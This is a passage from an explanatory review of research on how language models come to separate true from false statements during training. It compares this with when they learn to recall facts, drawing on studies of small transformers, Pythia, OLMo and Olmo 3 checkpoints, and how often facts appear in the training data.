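After these three updates, all four blocks are present with the right signs, and the remaining entries of W are tiny. The paper gives a coefficient of −1 for the subject after the second update, but its gradient formula gives about −0.35. With that value, the rule by which an answer adds its subject is only a quarter as strong as the rule by which it subtracts itself. This fits the trained matrix, where the weaker rule appeared last.

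False texts play almost no role in the proof, because their random answers average out. The same blocks appear when ρ = 1, meaning the model never sees a false text. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this by training the fixed-attention model only on true texts. It still separated true from false pairs and became less confident after false ones.

This complicates the argument that models track truth because it helps them predict text. At ρ = 1, tracking truth doesn't help prediction, yet the separation still appears as a by-product of removing leftover information from a statement the model has finished reading. A truth representation could therefore form even when detecting falsehood doesn't improve prediction, at least if the model has no easier way to remove that information.

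The theorem also uses three large updates on selected parts of the loss, while real training makes thousands of small updates on the whole loss. It shows which way the gradients point at the start, but it can't explain a long delay between recall and separation.

### What happens when the model learns everything

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn its attention pattern and token vectors as well as W. There were 512 subjects and 512 answers, but each activation had only 256 numbers, so the model could no longer reserve separate numbers for each token. It still had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. They set ρ to 0.99, trained on 50,000 batches of 128 texts, and averaged the results over five random seeds. During training, they fitted logistic regression probes to balanced sets of true and false texts.

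| Batches | Texts seen | False texts among them | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128,000 | about 1,300 | Recalls more than 99% of answers in true texts |
| 7,500 | 960,000 | about 9,600 | Begins to separate true from false |
| 50,000 | 6.4 million | about 64,000 | End of training |

By batch 1,000, the model gave the correct second answer a probability close to 1 even after a false first pair. It kept doing so for thousands of batches, although this caused a large loss on nearly every false text. Around batch 7,500, the probe's AUC rose abruptly and the probability of the correct answer after a false pair began to fall.

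The model had recalled the facts long before this jump, so the jump can't come from learning them one at a time. A shared mechanism seems to have started working for all of them together. Averaging is also unlikely to explain the abruptness, because five runs that jumped at very different times would have averaged to a gradual curve.

The trained model resembles the hand-analysed one. Its attention at the second subject approximately averages the first subject and the first answer, and probes perform at chance before normalisation but succeed after it. The cancellation has partly moved into the token vectors. Along their main axis of variation, each subject's vector is roughly the negative of its answer's, so a subject and its correct answer cancel as soon as attention averages them.

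When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the token vectors at random values and used just 32 subjects, W developed almost the same blocks as before. With learned token vectors, the pattern in W was less complete and varied more between runs. Cancellation seems more robust than its exact location in the model.

The trained models differ from the fixed-attention model in where the separation appears. Theorem 2 applies at the answer token, where most studies of truth representations would place their probe because the statement ends there. In the trained models, this token contains little information about truth. Ravfogel and colleagues report a final AUC of 0.57 there and 0.91 at the second subject. A model that learns its attention pattern doesn't need to compare the subject and answer until it can use the result. A researcher who probed only the end of the statement would wrongly conclude that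 this model had barely learned to separate true from false.

The model also needs enough room. The following table gives the final AUC at the second subject for activations of different sizes.

| Subjects | 32 numbers | 64 numbers | 128 numbers | 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

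The separation never appears with 32 numbers. Above that size it appears everywhere, though somewhat more weakly when the model has more facts to store. At the answer token, no combination exceeds 0.62.

### How the share of true text changes the onset

Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with ρ set to 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. The separation appeared later when more of the text was true. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, where only about one batch in eight contains a false text, but it never appeared at ρ = 1.

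The failure at ρ = 1 contradicts the result with fixed attention because learned attention gives the model another way to clear the leftovers, which is to stop attending to the first pair. In true texts, the second subject is enough to predict the second answer, so ignoring the first pair does not hurt the prediction. But the activation at the second subject then contains no information about the first pair, so a probe there cannot detect whether that pair is true.

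Ravfogel and colleagues support this explanation by calculating how the attention weights change at the start of learning, and they find that attention moves away from the first subject and towards the second. They present the calculation for a value matrix that already has all four blocks, but they also assume that the model splits its probability evenly between the two subjects' answers. In a true text, that happens only before cancellation has formed. The calculation therefore fits an earlier stage best, when the recall block exists and the model could still remove the leftovers either by cancelling them or by ignoring the first pair.

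When some texts are false, a model that ignores the first pair loses its only clue about the second answer. This is probably why the separation persists at every ρ below 1. If so, the benefit of tracking truth is again part of the explanation, because it keeps the model using the first pair. But the calculation covers only true texts, and Ravfogel and colleagues say it doesn't explain why the separation still emerges when ρ is below 1.

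The paper also has no theory that predicts how long the delay should be. In the proof of Theorem 3, the useful gradients come from true texts, so with a fixed step size the blocks should form slightly faster as ρ increases, but in the trained models they formed more slowly. Something outside the theorem must control the delay, and the most obvious candidate is the small number of false texts that reward attention to the first pair.

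### More layers and more natural text

With more than one layer, a transformer can make the comparison at different tokens. In four of five runs with three layers, the answer token first gathered information from its subject, and the separation appeared at the answer token. In the second layer, the second subject copied the result from there. In other runs with more than one layer, Ravfogel and colleagues found the one-layer strategy, in which the second subject takes information directly from both earlier tokens. Two models that differ only in their random initial weights can therefore learn the same data equally well but differ in whether a probe at the end of a statement works.

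To get closer to ordinary language models, they trained small standard transformers on CounterFact sentences. The models had 2, 5 or 9 layers, each with two attention heads and a feed-forward network, and each model learned one type of fact. Each training text joined two sentences, either both true or both false, and 99% of the texts were true. False sentences used the answer from another sentence of the same type, such as another person's workplace.

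As before, the models quickly memorised the facts, then developed a linear separation and became less certain about answers in false texts. By the end, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Memorisation took about the same time across seeds, types of fact and model sizes. The runs differed mainly in how quickly the models lowered the probability of the correct answer in false texts.

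In a one-layer version, probe accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again. A researcher with widely spaced checkpoints could date the onset of the separation to either rise.

The two-phase pattern still appeared in these runs, which used feed-forward networks and real sentences. The runs don't test whether ordinary text would produce it, because the researchers built a perfect correlation between neighbouring statements into the data. The description also suggests that each true sentence had one fixed false counterpart. If so, the models could have memorised the false sentences too and recognised them without comparing them with the facts.

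### How far this reaches large models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Pythia-6.9B and found no evidence that normalisation itself creates the separation. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers. If normalisation created it, probes should fail just before a normalisation step and succeed just after it. They present the small model's mechanism as one way a truth representation can arise, probably not the only one.

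Other work on finished models also points to a more gradual process. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* followed the separation through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a smooth rise to a single peak at layer 16, with no steps or plateaus. It also found that attention's contribution at the peak layer separated true from false better than the feed-forward network's in all 14 small pretrained models tested, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.90.

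That is partly what the one-layer model predicts, since attention has to bring the subject and the answer together before they can be compared. But in most of these 14 models, attention's output is linearly separable without a further normalisation step, whereas in the one-layer model it becomes separable only after normalisation. By the middle of a deep network, attention receives activations that earlier layers have already normalised and transformed many times, so the comparison may have happened long before the peak.

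A one-layer model also can't reproduce the shift toward a more general truth direction in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the more general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. The one-layer model's training texts contain no negation, so its mechanism only has to detect whether an answer matches its subject. To judge "Paris is not in Japan", a model must also reverse the result of that comparison.

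## Does a model learn to recall facts before it can tell true from false?

The answer depends on how researchers test for each ability. In Pythia-6.9B, factual recall and the AUC of a truth probe rise almost together. Olmo 3 can complete many facts early in pretraining, but it can't reliably answer true-or-false questions about them until the last stage. When researchers teach invented facts to finished chat models, however, the models can verify a new fact before they can produce it.

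These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests require different things. A probe can succeed if the activations contain information about truth, while a true-or-false question also requires the model to turn that information into the right kind of answer. A recall test requires the model to rank the correct answer above every alternative.

### Recall and the probe in Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues see Pythia-6.9B as resembling their small transformers, which memorised the facts first and separated true from false much later. Recall and AUC have different chance levels, so one way to compare them is to divide each measure's rise above chance by its final rise above chance. At step 3,000, recall is at 24.2 / 87.5 = 28% of its final value, and the AUC's rise above chance is at (0.587 − 0.5) / (0.831 − 0.5) = 26% of its final value.

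| Step | Recall, % of final | Probe AUC above chance, % of final | Entropy gap, % of final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 28 | 26 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 50 | 55 |
| 20,000 | 75 | 77 | 69 |
| 40,000 | 83 | 78 | 64 |
| 80,000 | 94 | 90 | 81 |
| 143,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On this scale, recall is somewhat ahead at step 10,000 and the probe is slightly ahead at step 20,000, but neither difference means much. If the probe's test set had 100 items, sampling error alone would be about 17 percentage points at step 3,000. The final AUC is also noisy, and dividing by the value at step 130,000 instead would change the probe's 26% at step 3,000 to 31%.

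In the small transformers, the separation took about 7.5 times as many batches to appear as recall did. Pythia reached half of its final recall at about step 5,000. At the same ratio, its AUC would have stayed near 0.5 until about step 37,500, but it was already 0.759 by step 40,000.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that both the AUC and the entropy gap begin to rise before recall levels off. Their best evidence for a separate second phase comes from late in training. From step 80,000 to the end, the entropy gap grew by 24%, while recall rose only from 82.2% to 87.5%. But the share of facts the model got wrong fell by about 30% over the same period, from 17.8% to 12.5%, so recall was still improving too.

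Whether the rescaling is fair depends on why Pythia's AUC stops at 0.83. If the cause is permanent, such as ambiguous statements or too little data for the probe, then 0.83 is effectively the maximum and dividing by it makes sense. If the model was still learning to separate true from false at that point, dividing by the final value hides a lag. At steps 3,000, 5,000 and 20,000, recall was 24%, 44% and 66% of the way to a perfect score, while the probe was 17%, 30% and 51% of the way from chance to perfect. On this scale, recall leads at all three steps.

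The earlier idealised case, in which a probe separates only the facts that the model has learned, gives a rough estimate of the shortfall. In that case, the AUC would be 0.71 at 24.2% recall and 0.99 at the final recall of 87.5%, but Pythia's AUC was 0.587 and 0.831, respectively. The separation is therefore weaker than recall would allow, from when the signal first appears to the end of training. Some of the shortfall is probably due to unfinished learning, since the AUC in Olmo 3 kept rising for trillions of tokens.

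The Pythia data are therefore good evidence against a long early period in which a model recalls facts well but its activations don't separate true from false. They don't rule out separation growing more slowly than recall, and they can't show which comes first for individual facts. Suppose a model learns to recall another 10% of the facts every 1,000 steps, and its activations begin to separate true from false versions of each fact 500 steps after it learns to recall that fact. Recall would come first for every fact, but the share of facts recalled would never exceed the share separated by more than 5 percentage points.

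### How recall develops in OLMo-7B

When a model learns to recall a fact also varies with the type of fact and with how strictly researchers define recall. Hakimi and colleagues tested the revised OLMo-7B on 160 facts, using 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000 and the finished model. A typical prompt was "The headquarters of Zillow are in the city of". They recorded whether the correct answer's first token was the model's most probable next token, and whether it was among the ten most probable.

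Hakimi and colleagues divided the facts into two groups. The answers in the first were mostly places, with some languages and sports. The answers in the second were names of people, such as authors, chief executives and film directors. The model first answered 80% of the place facts correctly at step 25,000, after about 105 billion tokens (4% of the run). It didn't reach 80% on the name facts until step 70,000, after about 293 billion tokens (11% of the run). Accuracy on names also fluctuated more between checkpoints. The researchers attribute the delay to the training data containing many more prominent people than prominent places.

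Correct answers often became likely well before they became the most likely. For questions about a country's official language, the right answer was always among the top ten tokens by step 5,000, but it didn't always rank first until step 20,000. For names, top-ten accuracy was high from about step 65,000. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model learns the right set of candidates fairly early and learns to rank them later.

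A model in this intermediate state can already give a true answer more probability than most false ones without being able to recall it. Suppose that, for the location of a company's headquarters, it gives the right city a probability of 4%, one famous wrong city 10%, and each of 48 other cities about 1.8%. The model fails a recall test because the famous city ranks first. But the right city is more probable than 48 of the 49 wrong ones, so it will usually rank higher than a wrong city chosen at random. A model could therefore pass a test that compares true statements with random false ones before it passes a recall test, even though both tests depend on the same partly learned association.

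These recall times are probably earlier than those for facts in general, because Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts for which the finished model gave the first token of the correct answer a probability above 75%. The curves therefore leave out facts that the model learned poorly or not at all.

### Olmo 3 completes facts long before it can judge them

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) examined whether a model that gets a fact right in one question format also gets it right in others. They tested 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmark locations, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. The first 100 checkpoints came from the main pretraining stage, about 14,000 steps apart, and the other five came from later stages. The researchers looked at the model's answers and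 did not use probes.

Each fact appeared in six formats, with ten different wordings of each. Elhelo and colleagues measured the probability p of the first token of the correct answer and adjusted it for the chance level c of the format:

adjusted score = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A fact counted as reliably known in a format if its average adjusted score exceeded 0.6. A format "emerged" at the first checkpoint where at least a quarter of its facts met this threshold. The table gives the raw probability that corresponds to 0.6 and the step at which each format emerged.

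| Format | Task | Probability needed | Emergence step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" | 0.60 | 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word | 0.60 | 70,000 |
| Open question | Answer "What is the capital city of France?" | 0.60 | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the right answer from four | 0.70 | 99,000 |
| Negative multiple choice | Pick the wrong answer from two | 0.80 | 868,000 |
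| Verification | Label a statement true or false | 0.80 | after main pretraining |

Completion emerged 5% of the way through the main stage and negative multiple choice 61% of the way through. Verification had not emerged by the end of the second stage, but it passed the threshold by the end of the third, which trained the model on long documents. Elhelo and colleagues tested only the last checkpoint of each later stage, so they can't say exactly when in the third stage this happened.

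They then looked at the timing of individual facts. Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at step 80,000, and multiple choice emerges at step 99,000. If both formats draw on the same stored fact, the model should be able to answer the multiple-choice question about France by step 99,000. In general, fact f should appear in format t no later than

max(first step at which the model knows f in any other format, step at which format t emerges).

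Of the 1,380 combinations of a fact and a format, Elhelo and colleagues excluded 174 because the fact first appeared in that format, so there was no earlier format to carry it over from. They also dropped 175 late cases in which, by the expected step, the model no longer knew the fact elsewhere or no longer handled the format well enough. Of the remaining 1,031 combinations, 47.9% were late. Including the 175 dropped cases would raise this to about 55%.

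The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model gave a similar result, with 50.3% of 1,074 combinations late, but the cut-off mattered more for this model. Its failure rate was 44.7% when Elhelo and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4, and 33.5% when they raised it to 0.8. The smaller model's failure rate stayed close to 50% at all three cut-offs.

The ability to produce an answer usually carried over to recognising it, but the reverse was much less common. When the 7-billion-parameter model could complete a fact, the fact appeared on time in each of the other formats in 62% to 94% of cases. When the model knew a fact in one of the two multiple-choice formats, the fact appeared on time in the formats other than verification in only 3% to 42% of cases. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognising an answer requires less knowledge of the fact than producing it.

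Models learn the verification format last, long after they can produce answers. But once a model understands the format, it may need to learn less to recognize a particular fact as true than to recall it.

### Do the formats use the same stored fact?

Elhelo and colleagues also examined the internals of fully trained OLMo 2 models and Google's open Gemma 2 models. For each combination of a fact and a format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that the model needed for that combination and for little else. On questions about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

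In most runs, the search had to choose separate components for each format. When Elhelo and colleagues removed this restriction, the two sets for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

This helps explain why a model might be able to complete a fact but not verify it. However, the search rewarded sets that affected only one combination, so it favored components that the formats don't share. The formats may still share others. Verification was the hardest format to isolate, which suggests that it relies more than the others on components that also serve other purposes.

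### Finished models verify new facts before they can produce them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the opposite order when they taught new facts to models that had finished training. They wrote ten sentences expressing each of 150 made-up facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The names were invented, so the models couldn't have learned these facts during pretraining.

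They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger chat model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training data contained only the sentences, with no questions. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to answer questions such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

In all eight models, verification improved before recall. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while recall was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and closed faster in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. Verification improved first in nearly every subject area, from medicine to politics. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

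The false answers in the test may have been too easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, each false item paired a real question with an invented answer, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A finished model can reject this using facts it has already learned about malaria, and accuracy on these items barely changed during training. Most of the improvement in verification must therefore have come from accepting the correct pairs, which a model could do by recognising that two unusual names have appeared together. A stricter test would pair Blue Striped Axzazari with another invented cure from the training data.

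An experiment in which Davidson and colleagues changed a fact also suggests that familiarity plays a part. They replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to verify it, they still accepted it along with the new one. None of the training sentences said the old answer was now wrong. Verification in these models therefore behaves at least partly like memory of what they have read, and less like a judgement about which answer is currently true.

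Familiarity can also outlast recall. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above recall, especially in larger models.

To see whether the gap exists outside fine-tuning, they tested commercial models on facts with different amounts of public coverage. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the final score of a basketball game from around 2013 about 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. The false scores were within ten points of the real ones, which made them harder to dismiss than Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. The gap is therefore less likely to come only from easy false answers. But these tests used finished models, so they don't show which ability developed first.

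Other work has found no such gap. Davidson and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues in which Qwen-2 models were no better at verifying answers to common factual questions than at producing them. They suggest that the models had seen these facts so often that both abilities had reached their limit. That is plausible, but a test on a finished model can't show whether a gap closed during training or never existed.

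### Why the orders differ

| Evidence | Test for truth | What the model already knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Linear probe | Nothing, trained from random weights | Recall and probe rise nearly together |
| Elhelo and colleagues | True-or-false question, one token | Nothing, trained from random weights | Recall long before verification |
| Davidson and colleagues | True-or-false question, after reasoning | How to answer questions, but not the new facts | Verification before recall |

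The most important difference is probably whether the model already knows how to answer a true-or-false question. A model in pretraining has to learn facts and question formats at the same time. The chat models that Davidson and colleagues used had already learned the formats, so they only had to learn the new facts.

Elhelo and colleagues' data support this explanation. They analysed how much of the variation in the log probability of correct answers came from the format, the fact, the particular combination of the two, and the wording of the prompt.

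| Point in training | Format | Fact | Combination | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About step 14,000 | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of main pretraining | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| End of second stage | 36% | 13% | 12% | 39% |
| End of long-document stage | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| Finished chat model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

Early in training, the format affects the model's answers far more than the fact does. The format's influence drops sharply over the two short stages after main pretraining, when verification also emerges. Verification therefore seems to emerge late more because the model is learning to answer the question than because it is learning whether statements are true.

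Researchers could test this explanation by teaching the same invented facts to an Olmo 3 checkpoint from the middle of pretraining and to the finished chat model. If the explanation is right, the checkpoint should learn to complete the facts before it can verify them, while the chat model should learn to verify them first. Davidson and colleagues say nobody has yet tested their result directly at the scale of pretraining.

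A model that leans towards answering "True" can also fail a true-or-false test, even if its probabilities perfectly separate true statements from false ones. Suppose it gives "True" a probability of 90% after every true statement and 60% after every false one. Ranking statements by this probability would give an AUC of 1. But the average probability of the correct label is only (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, so the adjusted score is (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30, half of what Elhelo and colleagues required.

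The design of the prompt can reduce such problems. Elhelo and colleagues gave the model an instruction but no solved examples, which is difficult for a model that has only learned to continue text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) treats a linear classifier and a prompted judgement as separate measures of truth. For the prompted judgement, the model gets six solved examples and then chooses between A for correct and B for incorrect. The score is P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)], so any probability the model gives to invalid answers doesn't affect it. Rubin and colleagues similarly considered only the nine permitted labels when they compared a probe with a model's own answers about its activations. Verification might have emerged earlier in Olmo 3 with a test of this kind, though a bias towards "True" could still have lowered the score.

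Davidson and colleagues also let their models reason before answering, while Elhelo and colleagues measured the probability of a single token. This difference could matter because reasoning seems to let a model reach the same fact through other formats. In one of Elhelo and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, switching off the components used for a fact in one format cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. A model that reasons about a true-or-false question might, for example, recall the answer and compare it with the one proposed.

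Cut-offs and chance levels can also change the apparent order. When Elhelo and colleagues raised their cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8, completion never emerged in the 7-billion-parameter model, although it had been one of the first two formats to emerge at 0.6. In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 was right on 84% of verification questions on average and 50% of recall questions, a gap of 34 points. But guessing would get 50% of the verification questions right and almost none of the recall questions. Adjusting for chance as Elhelo and colleagues do lowers the verification score to 68% and the gap to 18 points.

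Even if a study clearly showed that models can tell true from false before they can recall facts, telling them apart could still depend on stored facts. In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model, the separation depends on how strongly each subject is linked to its correct answer, and the link doesn't have to be strong enough to make that answer the most probable one. A link too weak for the usual recall test to detect could therefore still produce a detectable difference between true and false statements.

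The same issue arises when comparing studies of a single model. Wu and Wei's truth probe had an AUC of 0.714 on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at step 10,000, while Elhelo and colleagues found that the completion format emerged at step 70,000. This gap does not necessarily mean that the model could tell true from false long before it could recall facts, because a format counts as having emerged only when the model reliably knows a quarter of the facts in it. In the idealised case used above for Pythia, a model needs to know only 24% of the facts to reach an AUC of 0.714. The studies used different facts, so the match may be a coincidence, but both results could describe a model that knows slightly less than a quarter of the facts it is tested on.

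## How do the amount and kind of training data set the timing?

A model usually learns to recall a fact sooner if it appears more often in the training data. The model's ability to separate true from false may depend on frequency in the same way, but no published study seems to have tested this over the course of training. The closest evidence is about recall, how models represent particular relations, and how fully trained models respond to rare names and unusual wording.

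Three quantities are easy to confuse: the total number of tokens a model has seen, the number of times a given fact has appeared, and the mix of true and false text. The first two rise together. A fact that appears once every million tokens appears 1,000 times in a billion tokens and 10,000 times in 10 billion, so researchers can't tell which one matters by following that fact alone. They can separate the two by comparing common and rare facts at one checkpoint, or facts that reach the same count at different checkpoints.

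Testing how the mix of true and false text affects timing requires training several models on different mixtures. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with their small transformers and found that the separation appeared later when more of the text was true. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that it may also matter whether the errors are random or follow a rule. A single run of a large public model can't show either effect, so the public checkpoints mainly offer evidence about tokens and counts.

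### How often a subject and its answer must appear together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They asked whether one linear formula could stand in for the model's own computation of the answer. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at his name in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The formula is

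o ≈ βWs + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. To find W, they measured how small changes in s affect o and averaged the results over eight examples. The number β corrects the scale for each relation.

Each formula was tested by using it to edit the model's activations, for example to make the model predict "guitar" for Miles Davis. The causality score is the share of these edits that produce the intended prediction.

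To relate this score to the training data, they reconstructed the training batches for OLMo-1B and the revised OLMo-7B and counted how often a subject and its answer had appeared in the same training sequence up to each checkpoint. The search covered about 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens and took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, they didn't have the exact batches, so they used document counts for the whole dataset.

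The causality score correlated more strongly with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). The table shows the average count above which the mean causality score exceeded 0.9. The paper's abstract swaps the figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B.

| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1,097 |
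| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

In the OLMo models, the threshold held at all eight checkpoints tested, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. If a relation's average count had passed the threshold by the earliest checkpoint, the formula very probably already worked at that checkpoint. A pair that appears together 100,000 times, spread evenly over 2 trillion tokens, reaches 2,000 co-occurrences after 40 billion tokens, while a pair with only 2,000 in total doesn't reach that count until the end of the run.

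The threshold is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so it doesn't show how often any single fact must appear. A model can also recall facts without a good linear formula. After five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although its causality score for that relation was only 44% and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The evidence is also correlational, and common relations may be easier to represent for reasons other than their frequency.

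Each of these formulas maps a subject to its answer within a single relation, whereas a truth direction separates correct from incorrect statements across many relations. It is reasonable to infer that frequency affects both, because in the one-layer transformer the separation depends on how strongly each subject is linked to its correct answer. But a probe might detect a link far too weak for an intervention to work, so the thresholds above may not apply to truth.

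Models also seem to separate true from false less well when the facts are obscure. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a training-free axis separated true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B with an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs about common facts and 0.792 on 250 CounterFact pairs, many of them about obscure facts. The model could correctly complete only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. However, the study doesn't measure how often the facts appear in the training data, and the two sets of statements differ in other ways.

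### What each exposure adds

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model reads a fact it has never seen. They resumed OLMo-7B's training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model read the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart, in one condition, ten paraphrases in another, and the passage once in a third. The researchers then tracked the log probability of the correct phrase in test sentences.

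Each exposure raised the log probability within a few dozen steps, and the gain then faded. The gain per exposure was about the same at all three checkpoints, even when the researchers used the same learning rate throughout, so further training did not make a model faster at learning new facts. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. According to the researchers, further training helps because it exposes the model to more facts, more often, until the accumulated gains are large enough to change its answers.

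One result suggests that the total number of training tokens also matters. The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model learned much more erratically than the later ones, so a small model may need a certain amount of general training before it can learn facts steadily.

As the model forgot, the share of the gain it retained fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure, so it would lose as much between 100 and 200 steps after exposure as between 200 and 400. Identical repeats produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster. But at the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, gains on reworded test sentences faded at the same rate in both conditions.

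Chang and colleagues use these curves to propose a "learnability threshold". If the gap between two appearances of a fact is long enough for the model to lose the whole gain from the first, the fact will never become probable enough for the model to produce, however long training lasts. This remains a hypothesis because they reached it by extending the fitted lines.

The spacing of a fact's appearances in the training data may matter as well as their number, but the OLMo-7B results suggest that spacing may not matter much for fairly common facts. A pair that reached 2,000 co-occurrences by the 41-billion-token checkpoint had appeared about once every 5 training steps, while one that took until the 2-trillion-token checkpoint had appeared about once every 200. The same threshold seems to have held for both, despite the fortyfold difference in spacing. Spacing could still limit the learning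 of much rarer facts.

### Why recall can stall before it starts

Recall doesn't necessarily improve gradually, even when each exposure brings a gradual gain. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies of people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The default model had eight layers and about 44 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. They tested it on sentence forms it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

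The models went through three phases. First, they quickly learned which attribute values were common in the population. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible from these overall frequencies alone, without information about any individual. Finally, they began to link people with their attributes.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. If the number of people doubles, each person appears half as often, so a plateau twice as long gives each person about the same number of appearances. This fits the idea that a model must see a fact a certain number of times to learn it.

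Another experiment shows why that number isn't a fixed property of the fact. Zucchet and colleagues trained new models while replacing their attention patterns with those of a partly trained reference model. Patterns from early in the plateau helped little, but patterns from after it removed the plateau. The slow step is therefore learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. The model uses this ability for every fact, so once it has learned to do this, further facts become easier to learn.

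A few frequently repeated people can help a model develop the ability sooner. In one experiment, the i-th most common person appeared with probability

p(i) ∝ i^(−α),

where α = 0 makes everyone equally common and larger values make the distribution more uneven. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 630 times as often as the rarest. The drawback is that the model then learns the rare people slowly. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone equally gave the benefits of both, and the final models knew more.

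These experiments studied recall in small models trained on very regular text. A truth representation could have its own plateau, since Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers recalled the facts long before they separated true from false. If a few common facts were enough to build the shared mechanism, the model might then need fewer exposures to rarer facts before it could separate true from false statements about them. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have varied how often facts appear in such a model's training data while probing the model for truth.

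As soon as the models learned facts about people in the training data, they began to make confident, wrong predictions about people they had never seen. Growing confidence is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a particular fact.

### What counts as an appearance

Counting how often a fact appears is harder in natural text, because the same fact can appear in different languages, under different names and in different wording. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the first 400,000 steps of the revised OLMo-7B. In English, recall reached about 80% after 50,000 steps, or 209 billion tokens, and barely improved afterwards.

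The study estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its answer. Across the languages, frequency and recall were only weakly correlated after 20 and 41 billion tokens, but the correlation was 0.95 after 125 billion and 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. The counts cover the whole dataset, not just the text each checkpoint had seen. If the data are well shuffled, this shouldn't affect the correlation much, because the count up to a given checkpoint is roughly the same fraction of the full count for every fact, which shifts all the frequencies by about the same amount on a logarithmic scale. The weak early correlation might mean that some shared ability was still limiting recall, as in the plateau experiments, but the study didn't test this.

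Frequency predicts average recall better than it predicts whether the model recalls a particular fact. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly, hardly better than the roughly 80% from guessing that the model recalls every fact. The best cut-offs in other languages ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. Many of the errors in these languages were facts the model recalled even though they rarely appeared in the language. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, especially where names are the same or similar in both languages.

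Names cause a similar problem within one language. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the total frequency of an entity with the frequency of the name used in a question. Both predicted accuracy in Pythia-12B, but the entity's total frequency was the stronger predictor. Exposure to one name evidently helps with another, so counting only one name would underestimate how often the model has seen the entity.

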